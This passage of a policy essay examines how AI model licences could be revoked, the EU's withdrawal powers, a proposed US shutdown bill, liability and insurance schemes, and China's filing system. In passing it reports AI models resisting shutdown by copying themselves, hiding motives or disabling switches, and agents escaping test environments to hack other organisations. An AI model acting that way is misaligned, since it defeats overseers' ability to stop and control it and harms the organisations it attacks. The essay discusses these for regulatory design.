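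A company applying for its first licence usually lacks this protection, because it only hopes to get one. An authority will therefore generally find it easier to refuse a model a licence than to revoke one already granted, even on the same evidence.

American drug law lets the health secretary suspend a drug's approval immediately if it poses an "imminent hazard" to public health. The secretary must make this decision personally and then offer the company a fast hearing. Joseph Califano first used the power in July 1977, against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood. He considered how many patients the drug might kill during the ordinary procedure, and what would happen to patients who suddenly had to stop taking it. His order took effect after 90 days, to give doctors time to move patients to other treatments. A federal court refused to block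 it.

A danger could therefore count as "imminent" even if spread over months. That reading would suit AI better than the narrow one Anthropic's draft bill might allow, so a legislature should define "imminent" in the statute.

### Withdrawing too late, and withdrawing wrongly

An authority can err by leaving a dangerous product in use or by withdrawing one that was safe enough. The FAA left a dangerous product in use with the Boeing 737 MAX. After the first crash, it estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the fault was not fixed, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. A second crash followed in March 2019, and the FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after China and Europe had done so.

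Lotronex, a drug for irritable bowel syndrome, is closer to the second error. Its manufacturer withdrew it in November 2000 after reports of severe bowel damage and several deaths. Patients who had found no other effective treatment then campaigned for its return, and in 2002 the FDA allowed it back with restrictions. The danger was real, but it now seems that restricting the drug would have been better than withdrawing it completely.

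Suppose an authority receives a warning about M that has a 10% chance of being correct. If it is correct, M does 100 units of harm each day it runs, so leaving it on does an expected 10 units of harm a day. In M's first month, switching it off would mean a loss to its users of 1 unit a day, so the authority should suspend it. A year later, hospitals and banks have built M into their work, and the loss would be 20 units a day. The authority should now leave M running, even though the evidence is the same. If those users had a tested substitute that cut their loss to 4 units a day, the authority should again suspend M.

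So a regulator may have both good and bad reasons to hesitate once many people depend on a product. Hospitals that lose a service know immediately whom to blame, while people harmed by a delay may never learn that an official could have prevented the harm. Officials may also be reluctant to admit that they approved something dangerous. In 2004 Merck withdrew Vioxx, a painkiller that raised the risk of heart attacks. David Graham, an FDA safety scientist, then told the Senate that the office that had approved a drug was typically the greatest obstacle to dealing with its dangers. An AI authority could reduce this problem by giving the power to suspend a licence to people who had not worked on approving it.

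### What can actually be stopped

Revocation works only if the holder can physically stop the activity, and if stopping it removes most of the danger.

| Licensed thing | How it stops | What remains afterwards | Can the authority correct a mistaken withdrawal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Pilots land and don't take off again | Parked aircraft that need maintenance | Yes, after inspections |
| Medicine | Pharmacies stop selling it and return their stock | Tablets in patients' homes, and patients who still need treatment | Yes, though some patients may have suffered meanwhile |
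| Reactor | Operators stop the chain reaction in seconds | Hot fuel that needs cooling | Yes, though a restart may take months |
| Hosted model | The developer switches off the service | The weights, and any programs or accounts the model created | Yes, often within hours |
| Downloaded weights | The developer removes the file from its website | Every copy that people have already downloaded | Yes, by restoring the file |

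American law keeps a reactor licence in force after the plant has closed for good, because the fuel still needs cooling. The operator loses the right to run the reactor but must keep looking after it until the commission ends the licence. A reactor produces about 6% of its full heat just after shutdown, and roughly half a percent a day later. In a large plant, that half a percent is about 15 megawatts, enough to melt the fuel if cooling fails. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but three melted after the tsunami cut the power to their cooling systems.

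An AI licence should work similarly. A developer that has lost permission to offer M still has M's weights, and someone could steal them. If revocation cancelled the whole licence, it would also cancel the duty to guard the weights. The authority should instead withdraw the permission to operate M and keep the security conditions in force until the developer has destroyed every copy or moved the last one to a safe place.

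A hosted model is fairly easy to stop if it doesn't interfere, as the shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 showed. But Semafor noted that advanced models can resist being switched off by copying themselves across the internet, hiding their motives or disabling the switch, and that researchers had caught models trying all three. An inspector should therefore test the shutdown before the developer opens the service, and the controls should run on computers that the model can't reach.

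Revoking a licence has very little effect on weights that people have already downloaded. The authority can order the developer, and websites and cloud companies in its jurisdiction, to remove the file, but it can't find copies on private computers. Publishing the weights is therefore effectively permanent, and an authority should demand much stronger evidence before allowing it.

The earlier formula shows how much stronger. Suppose again that a safe release gains 1 and a dangerous one loses 100, but that the authority can withdraw a hosted model in time to prevent 90% of the loss. A dangerous release then loses only 10, and the expected value is

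(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 10 = 1 − 11*p*.

Hosting M is worthwhile if its chance of being dangerous is below 1/11, or about 9%. If withdrawal prevents none of the loss, as with published weights, the limit is about 1%. The difference is smaller when harm comes quickly. If a cyberattack is over before anyone notices, withdrawing a hosted model might prevent only half of the loss, which would lower the limit for hosting to about 2%.

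Supporters of open models would point out that permanence also protects users. A hospital with its own copy keeps it if the developer goes bankrupt, raises its prices or loses its licence because of a political quarrel. This is an advantage when withdrawing the model would be a mistake, but it is a poor reason to publish a model that could help somebody start a pandemic.

### Copies, descendants and use inside the company

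Suppose the authority revokes M's licence. The developer may have copies at three cloud companies, twenty fine-tuned versions, the smaller model S that it trained on M's answers, and several hundred employees who use M every day. An order only to stop offering M would not cover most of these.

The order should cover every copy under the developer's control, including those at cloud companies and on customers' premises. The developer should not delete them all, because investigators may need the weights to find out what went wrong. It could keep one copy offline at an approved site.

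If the authority suspends M, it should also suspend every fine-tuned version of M, because these probably share M's faults. It should let the developer bring back any version that the developer can show is free of the fault. The suspension should also cover versions that customers have fine-tuned on the developer's computers.

If model M loses its licence, a model S that was distilled from it (trained on its answers) still has its own licence, so what happens to S should depend on why M lost its licence. If M contained too much knowledge about making pathogens, S may have learned the same things, and the authority should suspend S until the developer has tested it. If only M's filter failed and S uses a different one, S can probably stay in service. To know which models to check, the authority needs a list of every model that the developer has trained on M's answers. If other developers also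 trained models on M's answers, the authority would have to find those developers first.

**Use inside the company.** If the authority revoked the licence because criminals were misusing M, vetted employees could perhaps continue to use it. If M had tried to escape its developer's control, internal use might be the greatest danger, especially if M was writing the company's security software or training its successor. Researchers may still have to run M to understand the fault, so the revocation could end all ordinary internal use but allow named researchers to test M on isolated computers.

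### Moving a hospital to another model

A hospital that uses M to sort test results can't easily do without it for a month. The authority could set different dates for different users, as Califano did for patients by delaying his order. If the danger comes from anonymous members of the public, the authority could close the public service immediately and let hospitals continue for 90 days. If M itself has begun to falsify results, hospitals should be the first to stop using it.

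The substitute for M might be an earlier version, a rival's model or staff working by hand. An earlier version is the easiest to install, since the hospital's software already works with it, but it may have the same fault. A rival may lack the computers to serve everybody. If M handled 30% of all requests and the other companies handled 70%, they would need about 43% more capacity (30/70) to take on M's users. Hospitals and utilities would need a right to be served first. A hospital could also keep a downloaded model on its own computers, since the best downloadable models are only some months behind the leading hosted ones.

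These arrangements take time, so the authority should require them before a crisis. A licence could forbid the developer to supply M for critical work unless the customer has a substitute and has used it for a full day within the past year. That would be expensive for small hospitals, and some might decide not to use AI for such work. But without a condition like this, the authority might be unable to suspend M safely.

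### The European Commission's power to withdraw a model

Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the European Commission can already request that a provider restrict the availability of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply. Before the Commission makes a request, its AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding.

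For AI systems, the Act defines withdrawal as stopping further supply and recall as getting the product back, taking it out of service or disabling it. If the same meanings apply to models, the Commission could use a withdrawal to end new downloads, but it would have no way to recall copies on private computers.

Providers have rights similar to those of an American licence holder. SpringLex's *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model* (2024) shows that these rights come from the EU's general law on product inspections. Under that law, an authority must give its reasons and normally allow a company at least ten working days to respond. In an emergency, it can act first and hear from the company afterwards.

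The European Commission added an emergency procedure of its own in July 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding (one that the evidence supports at first sight) that the provider has broken the Act.

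The European Commission began enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reported that the AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if these fail. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, a Commission spokesman, asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, said the Commission could withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

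By early December there was no report that the Commission had withdrawn or recalled any model. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations that summer. The investigations could open in December or January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to the companies and was assessing their replies.

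These cases may also show whether the Act covers models still in testing. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office asked about security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing, but people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. Even if they do, the Commission's power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model applies to its availability on the market, so it might not stop a company's own staff from using the model.

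The Commission's power is a stop order, since a provider needs no permission to put a model on the market. For a hosted model, the order could have much the same effect as revocation, because the service would have to close in the EU. But the Commission has to find a reason to intervene, and it may find one only after people have downloaded the weights.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a shutdown bill on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The bill would let homeland security officials order companies to shut down dangerous models (Rozen, 2026, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*). A supporter quoted by Lieu's office said that no existing law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down.

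The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to systems built with computing power worth more than $100 million. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It would have to maintain the technical ability to stop the model from answering, cut off users and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after deciding that a "covered incident" had happened. Such incidents include:

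- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The last two would let the Secretary act before anybody was hurt. They are also broad enough to cover an agent that changes a minor safety setting without permission, although the order must be proportionate to the incident.

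A company that received an order would have to preserve the weights, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied, which officials would then check. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying the order could cost up to $20 million a day. The bill sets no end date for an order, so the model would stay off if officials delayed, whereas under the FRONTIER Act's stop order their delay would eventually let the model return.

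The bill deals with dependence on AI models more practically than most proposals. When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider both the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and measures short of a shutdown, such as slowing the model, disabling one ability, or moving users to a backup or an earlier version. However, the bill would not require hospitals or utilities to have a backup. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reported that the shutdown power raised concerns about business continuity.

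The bill's definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack on Hugging Face began in a cybersecurity evaluation, so OpenAI could argue that the bill would not have covered the event its sponsors cited to support it. The government could reply that the test ended when the agents broke into someone else's computers, but the text is unclear on this. The bill also would not cover a model that a company used only internally, and probably would not cover one that a developer released only as a download.

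This power is also a stop order, because a developer could release a model without permission. If Congress passed both this bill and the FRONTIER Act, the courts would have to reconcile them, because the FRONTIER Act would make its own stop order exclusive.

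## Liability settled in advance

Switching off a model does not compensate the people it has already harmed. They would normally have to sue and, in an ordinary negligence case, prove that the developer was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm. The court may take years to decide, and by then the developer may have no money left. With advance liability, the law settles who will pay, and where the money will come from, before the developer gets its licence.

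### The parts of advance liability

Under strict liability, a victim has to prove that the activity caused the harm, but not that anybody was careless. American courts have long applied it to blasting with explosives, because even a careful blaster sometimes damages the house next door. Channelling directs every claim to one party, so victims don't have to work out which supplier made the faulty part. A cap limits what that party owes, and a financial security requirement makes it prove that it can pay.

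The rules for oil tankers include all of these. Under an international convention, a tanker's owner is strictly liable for nearly all pollution from a spill, and victims generally can't sue the crew or the company that chartered the ship. The cap on the owner's liability rises with the size of the ship. A tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil must have a certificate of insurance.

Strict liability, security and a liability cap work much less well alone than together. A cap alone helps only the company, and strict liability without security can leave victims with a judgment against a company that has no assets. If the company has security but isn't strictly liable, victims can spend ten years arguing with an insurer about fault.

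### Nuclear power

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when power companies and reactor makers were unwilling to go ahead without a limit on their liability. A reactor operator must have the Act's cover to hold a licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives these sums for large reactors as of July 2025.

| Layer | Who pays | Most it can provide for one accident |
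|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurers of the site | $500 million |
| Deferred premiums | The owners of all 95 reactors in the pool, up to about $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge of 5% | The same owners, up to about $7.9 million per reactor | About $750 million |
| Anything above that | Nobody, until Congress decides | No fixed sum |

The industry's liability is capped at about $16.3 billion. In return, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), reactor owners must assume all liability for nuclear damage to the public, and they give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation. The private insurance is fairly cheap, with an average premium in 2025 of about $1.1 million for a site with one reactor, or 0.22% of the sum insured.

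Owners pay the deferred premiums only after a serious accident. Each then owes the same amount per reactor, whether or not its own plant was at fault, so each has a reason to worry about how the others run theirs. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up an institute whose engineers inspect and grade every American plant.

Three Mile Island is also the largest test of the insurance so far. Adjusters were advancing living expenses to evacuated families within days, and some families later returned what they hadn't spent. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, about half of the $140 million then available, although the last lawsuit didn't end until 2003. Paying for a much larger accident would take longer, because each owner owes at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, and collecting the full deferred premiums at that rate would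 take more than six years.

Most other nuclear countries follow the Paris Convention of 1960 or the Vienna Convention of 1963. Both make the operator alone liable, even if it was not at fault, and require it to hold financial security. In the United States, victims can still sue a reactor's supplier, but the operator's cover pays. A third treaty, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, came into force in 2015 and adds money from other member countries. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, it would provide only about $57 million for an accident in the United States.

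Removing a cap on liability adds little for victims if nobody has arranged the money to pay them. Japan sets no cap, so the owner of the Fukushima plant was liable for all the damage from the 2011 disaster, but it had financial security of only ¥120 billion, then about $1.5 billion. Damage to the public has exceeded $90 billion, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, and the Japanese government had to help pay.

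### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics of Price-Anderson see the cap as a subsidy, because operators don't have to insure against the worst accidents they could cause. If three reactors at one American site released radiation at the same time, the owners' liability would be capped at $47.8 billion, about half the damage from the similar accident at Fukushima. Heyes (2002), in *Determining the Price of Price-Anderson*, argued that private investors generally choose well between technologies, but only if they face the full consequences of their choices.

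Supporters reply that ordinary lawsuits might pay victims later or not at all, and that the system has cost taxpayers very little. No accident has yet used up the private insurance. The Congressional Budget Office, writing when the cap was about $10 billion, agreed that the cap was a subsidy but thought it was probably worth less than 1% of the cost of power from a new plant.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group critical of nuclear subsidies, pointed out that reactor owners could buy far more insurance for their own property and lost business than the industry said was available for harm to other people. This is a good reason to doubt that the cap simply reflects what insurers can bear. A cap below the possible harm is always a subsidy to some extent. Economists can estimate the size of that subsidy for reactors from studies of accident risk, but nobody could estimate it with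 much confidence for frontier AI.

### Shavell's four questions

Shavell (1983) argues in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* that whether a government should rely on lawsuits or control a dangerous activity beforehand depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

Liability leaves a company to choose its own precautions, so it works best when the company understands the risk better than the government does. An AI developer usually does, but governments keep some of the relevant knowledge secret, such as how terrorists are trying to obtain pathogens. In Shavell's (1983) *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, companies that underestimate a common danger known to the regulator take too little care, even when they expect to pay for the harm. The developer's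 knowledge is therefore a reason to rely on liability for faults such as bad tax advice, but a much weaker one when the danger is biological.

The same model shows what happens when a company can't pay. Suppose it spends *x* on care, which leaves a probability *p*(*x*) of an accident causing harm *h*. If victims sue with probability *q* and the company has assets *y*, it will choose the *x* that minimises

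*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*).

The best level of spending on care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*, where *x* is what a firm spends on care, *p*(*x*) is the probability of harm at that level of spending, and *h* is the size of the harm. The firm spends too little on care if its assets are smaller than the harm or if victims might not sue.

Some AI developers are now worth enormous sums on paper, such as Anthropic, which was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market in November 2026, according to the Associated Press. But most of a company's market value reflects profits investors expect it to make later, and those expectations would collapse if its model had just killed thousands of people. A start-up might have little more than rented chips and some cash. The risk that a developer couldn't pay for the harm it caused is therefore a strong argument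 for controlling the largest risks in advance, but a weak one for doing the same with everyday harm by large companies.

Whether victims would sue depends on how the harm happens. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, records showed whose agents they were. If somebody used a downloaded model to make a virus, there might be no record, and investigators might never find the culprit. Even if they did, a court might hold the culprit responsible and not the developer.

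Liability is usually cheaper to administer than regulation, because a regulator costs money every year, while a lawsuit costs money only after harm has happened. But lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate people. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) reports that American victims receive roughly half of the money awarded, and most of the rest goes to lawyers and administration. Under the federal programme for vaccine injuries, victims receive an estimated 85%. A licensing office would also cost little compared with the harm at issue, because so few American companies are at the frontier.

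Liability therefore suits frequent, moderate harm that victims can trace, and prior control suits catastrophes. In Shavell's model, using both is often best. The regulator can then set a lower minimum standard, because fear of lawsuits makes the riskier companies do more than the minimum. But if companies could pay only a tiny part of the harm, liability adds nothing to a well-chosen standard.

### A $10 billion company and a $1,000 billion disaster

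Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1,000 billion in harm, and a precaution costing $1 billion would halve that risk. The precaution would reduce expected harm by 0.005 × $1,000 billion = $5 billion, so it is worth taking. But the company can't lose more than the $10 billion it has, so the precaution would reduce its own expected loss by only 0.005 × $10 billion = $50 million, far less than the precaution costs. Making the company strictly liable, or removing a cap on its liability, wouldn't change this.

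A licence could instead require insurance. Assume that the insurer can see whether the company has taken the precaution, and that it charges a premium equal to the payout it expects.

| Compulsory cover | What the precaution saves the company | Is it worth $1 billion to the company? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | No |
| $16.3 billion, as under Price-Anderson | About $130 million | No |
| $190 billion | $1 billion | It breaks even |
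| $1,000 billion | $5 billion | Yes |

The first three savings include the lower risk to the company's own $10 billion, which it would still lose in a disaster larger than its cover. With full cover, the only saving is in the premium, which falls from $10 billion to $5 billion. The company would then pay $6 billion in total, including the precaution. If it couldn't earn that much from the model, it would have to give the model up. That would be the right result unless customers gained a lot more from the model than they paid.

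If the insurer could not see what precautions each company took, it would have to charge careful and careless companies the same premium, and a fully insured company would have no financial reason to be careful. Compulsory cover therefore works only if the insurer can inspect the developer, and the insurer would need many of the same experts as a licensing authority.

Private insurers couldn't offer anything close to $1,000 billion of cover. After the attacks of September 2001, many stopped covering terrorism, and in 2002 Congress created a programme in which the government shares the losses. Even that programme is capped at $100 billion a year, only slightly more than half the cover at which the company in the example would break even.

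An authority can still require a smaller sum. American rocket companies need insurance to get a launch licence, and the Federal Aviation Administration sets the amount for each launch by calculating the largest loss that is reasonably likely. The law caps the required cover for harm to the public at $500 million. An AI authority has no comparable way to calculate this loss, so its figure would be partly a guess. A government could also insure the losses that private insurers won't cover and charge developers for it, but if it underestimated the risk, it would be subsidising the most dangerous models.

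Compulsory insurance of a few billion dollars would help the victims of a cyberattack on a hospital network. It would do very little to prevent a $1 trillion disaster, so it can't replace the power to refuse a licence.

### What insurers cover in 2026

Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity, and disclosed a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance hadn't fully paid for (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The company also doubted that its policies would provide "sufficient coverage" for large-scale harm (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

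Businesses that merely use AI may also lose cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced an exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies, according to the law firm Fenwick. Insurance Journal (2026) describes three versions:

- one excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel
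- another excludes only personal and advertising injury
- the third excludes bodily injury and property damage under the part of a policy that covers a firm's products and finished work

Insurers can choose whether to adopt the exclusions. By July, many had asked state regulators for permission to use them, but nobody knew how many would. The insurer Berkley had gone further with an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes.

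Many older policies don't mention AI, so they may cover it by accident. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September that the market was split and that this silence could lead to disputed claims. Cover for hacking was similarly unclear until insurers began to exclude hacking from ordinary policies and insure it separately. Some insurers already sell AI cover, including the reinsurer Munich Re, which has insured businesses against badly performing AI since 2018.

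In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) wants the government to help build a proper market for AI insurance, so that insurance speeds up the use of AI. Such a market would help a firm that wants to use a chatbot safely, but it wouldn't solve the problem of a disaster whose losses exceed what insurers can pay.

Frontier developers could also insure one another, as reactor owners do. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer, owned by the companies it covers, that would enforce safety standards, review incidents and pay for shared research. If ten developers each promised $5 billion after an accident, and private insurance added $1 billion to the total, victims could claim up to $51 billion, three times as much as after a reactor accident.

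The nuclear model doesn't fit AI perfectly. Reactor owners mostly sell power in different places and have little to lose by sharing what they know, whereas AI developers compete fiercely. A disaster would also reduce the value of every AI company just when each had to pay $5 billion. The authority could make it easier for them to pay by requiring them to set some of the money aside beforehand.

If an AI licence requires insurance, the authority should read the policy before accepting it. A policy with the new exclusions would satisfy a condition that required only "liability insurance", and might pay victims nothing. The insurer should also have to warn the authority before cancelling a policy, so that the developer can't keep operating without cover.

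### When a licence protects its holder

A licence can also make victims worse off by giving the holder a defence in court. Two US Supreme Court decisions show how much this depends on the wording of the licensing law.

A balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery during an operation, and he sued the manufacturer. The FDA had examined the catheter under its strictest procedure. The federal law on medical devices forbids states to impose safety requirements that differ from or add to the federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a jury verdict against the design would be such a requirement, so the lawsuit failed.

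The plaintiff in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), Diana Levine, was a Vermont musician who lost part of her arm after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug by a risky method. The FDA had approved the drug and its label, but a jury found the warning inadequate, and the Court let the verdict stand. The drug law had no clause like the one for devices, and the manufacturer could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA's permission.

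Even after *Riegel*, manufacturers can still be sued over the design of devices that reached the market by the shorter route, which is for products similar to existing ones. It makes sense to give these devices less protection because officials examine them less closely. The Court noted in *Riegel* that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on a full review and about 20 on the shorter one.

A legislature that licenses AI should state which rule it wants, because otherwise the courts will spend years working it out. Full protection has some merit if the authority has thoroughly examined a specific danger, since a jury may know much less about it. But a developer learns a lot about its model after release. If the licence fully protected the developer, it would have little financial reason to fix a new danger before the authority noticed. The *Wyeth* rule seems better for AI, at least for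 dangers that the developer discovered later or didn't disclose.

### Three proposals for AI

The bills and state transparency laws described earlier mostly leave compensation to the ordinary courts. Three proposals would change that in very different ways.

| Proposal | Grounds for liability | Cap | Money secured beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act | Strict, for catastrophes | None | No |
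| Weil | Strict, with extra damages for risks that nobody could pay for | None | Yes, through compulsory insurance |
| Ball | Ordinary law, but certified developers are protected from suits over customers' misuse | None | No |

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, released the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, a model bill for US states. The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable if a model caused a catastrophe, and would treat frontier development as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. It defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, at least 500 substantial injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. It adds up deaths, injuries and damage over 12 months, so 100 separate deaths from bad medical advice could qualify.

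A developer couldn't escape liability by showing that the model had acted unexpectedly. If several frontier developers had contributed to a model, the victims could recover everything from any one of them, and that developer could then seek a share from the others. This helps victims if one of the developers is bankrupt. But the bill doesn't require insurance or any other security, which is the part of advance liability that guarantees payment. The $10 billion company in the example would still save only $50 million by taking the precaution.

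Gabriel Weil, a law professor, tried to deal with that problem in a 2024 paper on tort law and catastrophic AI risk. Courts can't collect $1 trillion after a disaster, so Weil would have them charge for the risk earlier, when a similar failure causes a smaller accident that the developer can pay for. The court would add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's actual loss, to reflect the catastrophe that might have happened. American courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement Weil would drop in these cases.

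Suppose a model has a 10% chance of causing a $100 million accident, and a 0.01% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm through the same kind of failure. The developer could pay only $10 billion after the disaster, which leaves an expected unpaid harm of 0.0001 × $990 billion = $99 million. If the court adds $990 million in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happens, the developer's expected bill rises by 0.1 × $990 million = $99 million. This equals the expected unpaid harm, so the developer has the right incentive to be careful.

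That award is nearly ten times the victims' loss, about as high as the Supreme Court has been willing to allow. If the chance of disaster were 1%, as in the earlier example, the punitive damages would have to be $99 billion, and the $10 billion company couldn't pay them either. The method also works only if small accidents come first. An AI-designed pandemic might be the first accident of its kind, in which case no court would have had a chance to award punitive damages for the risk beforehand.

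Ball proposes reducing developers' liability in exchange for more oversight. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers every year. Developers could choose whether to join. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm its customers caused by misusing its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would still be liable for harm from its own use of a model, for example if the model escaped during testing and defrauded people. Ball suggests a legislature could limit full protection to incidents causing less than, say, $500 million in damage.

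The commission could discourage lenient auditing by revoking a private auditor's licence, and every developer the auditor had certified would lose its protection. Careful developers would therefore have a reason to avoid an auditor popular with careless developers.

Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone. A victim of telephone fraud can't sue the telephone company, and Ball thinks it would make as little sense to hold a developer responsible for everything people do with AI. Lawyers would also tend to sue the richest company involved, even if it was the least to blame. These worries are reasonable, but the comparison is weaker for a hosted model, because a power company can't tell what a customer is doing with its electricity, while a developer can read a request for help making nerve gas and refuse it.

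Under Ball's scheme, victims of misuse would give up a claim against the developer and get nothing definite in return. A legislature could fix this by making certified developers pay into a compensation fund. The scheme would also attract few developers if they had little fear of lawsuits. A law like the ARCH Act would make Ball's certificate far more valuable if it also covered claims under that law.

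### When somebody else alters the model

A reactor has one operator, so it is easy to decide who should face liability claims. This is harder for an AI model, because the developer, the business that deploys it and the user may all have changed something important.

If a customer fine-tunes M on the developer's own computers, the developer can screen the examples, test the new version and switch it off, so the developer should be liable to anyone the new version harms. The case for holding the developer liable is weaker if a hospital connects M to its drug pumps against the developer's written instructions, because the hospital knows far more about its pumps and patients. But if only the hospital were liable, victims would not be paid in full when the damages were more than it could afford.

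The ARCH Act would channel catastrophic claims to frontier developers and exempt cloud companies, users, universities and businesses that deploy models, though these could still be liable under other laws. The bill would also cancel any contract that made a customer repay the developer for its liability under the Act. That protects small businesses from agreeing to repay more than they own, but it goes too far in the hospital's case. A better rule would let victims claim from the developer first, then let the developer recover a reasonable share from a customer that had ignored clear safety instructions.

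Liability is harder to settle when the weights are published. If a stranger downloads M, removes its refusals and uses it in an attack, the stranger is the most to blame but probably can't pay. Under the ARCH Act, a developer that published the weights would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes during the next five years, including those caused by altered versions. Ball objects that any liability for open models would in practice be strict, because withholding the weights would always have been safer.

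If a licence also required financial security for those five years, an insurer would have to price the risk of anything anyone might do with the model. It would probably refuse, and smaller developers could then no longer publish frontier models. That may be the right result for the most dangerous models, but a legislature should decide it openly rather than leave it to insurers.

The ARCH Act's chain of responsible developers also includes the developer of a model that somebody distilled into another. If a rival secretly trained its own model on the original model's answers and the rival's model caused a catastrophe, the original developer could have to pay, unless it convinced a court that its contribution was too remote. The bill has no exception for copying without permission. It should have one, at least for developers that took reasonable steps to prevent the copying.

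## Two licence-like systems already applied to AI models: China and the United States

Since August 2023, companies in China have needed official clearance before offering a chatbot to the public. For 18 days in June 2026, the United States required a licence for foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. India also had a permission rule for two weeks. None of the liability proposals is law, and neither is any American bill that would make developers wait for approval.

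### China's filing system

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* came into force on 15 August 2023. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), led the seven government bodies that issued them. The measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A company or university that develops a model without offering it to the Chinese public is exempt.

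Article 17 applies to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes almost any public chatbot. The provider must carry out a security assessment and file under China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. Those rules read like ordinary registration, because a company can file up to ten working days after its service begins, and the only ground the rules give for rejecting a filing is that it is incomplete.

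In practice, the CAC runs a separate and much stricter filing process for generative AI. The provider sends its security assessment, test questions, list of blocked keywords and data-labelling rules to the CAC's provincial office. Officials there examine the documents and test the model. The national office makes the final decision, and the service opens to the public after it gets a filing number. Baidu, for example, unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to everyone until 31 August, when the first group of companies received clearance.

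Under China's Administrative Licensing Law, a ministry can't create a licence by issuing its own rules, and the Interim Measures are only ministry rules. That is probably why the process is called a filing. But a provider still has to wait for a decision from an official who can refuse, so the filing is a licence in most respects.

### Question banks and pass marks

A technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, published in February 2024, sets out what the security assessment must contain. It lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliability in specialised uses such as medicine. The provider must write its own banks of test questions and sample from them.

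| What the provider checks | Smallest bank allowed | Smallest sample allowed | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
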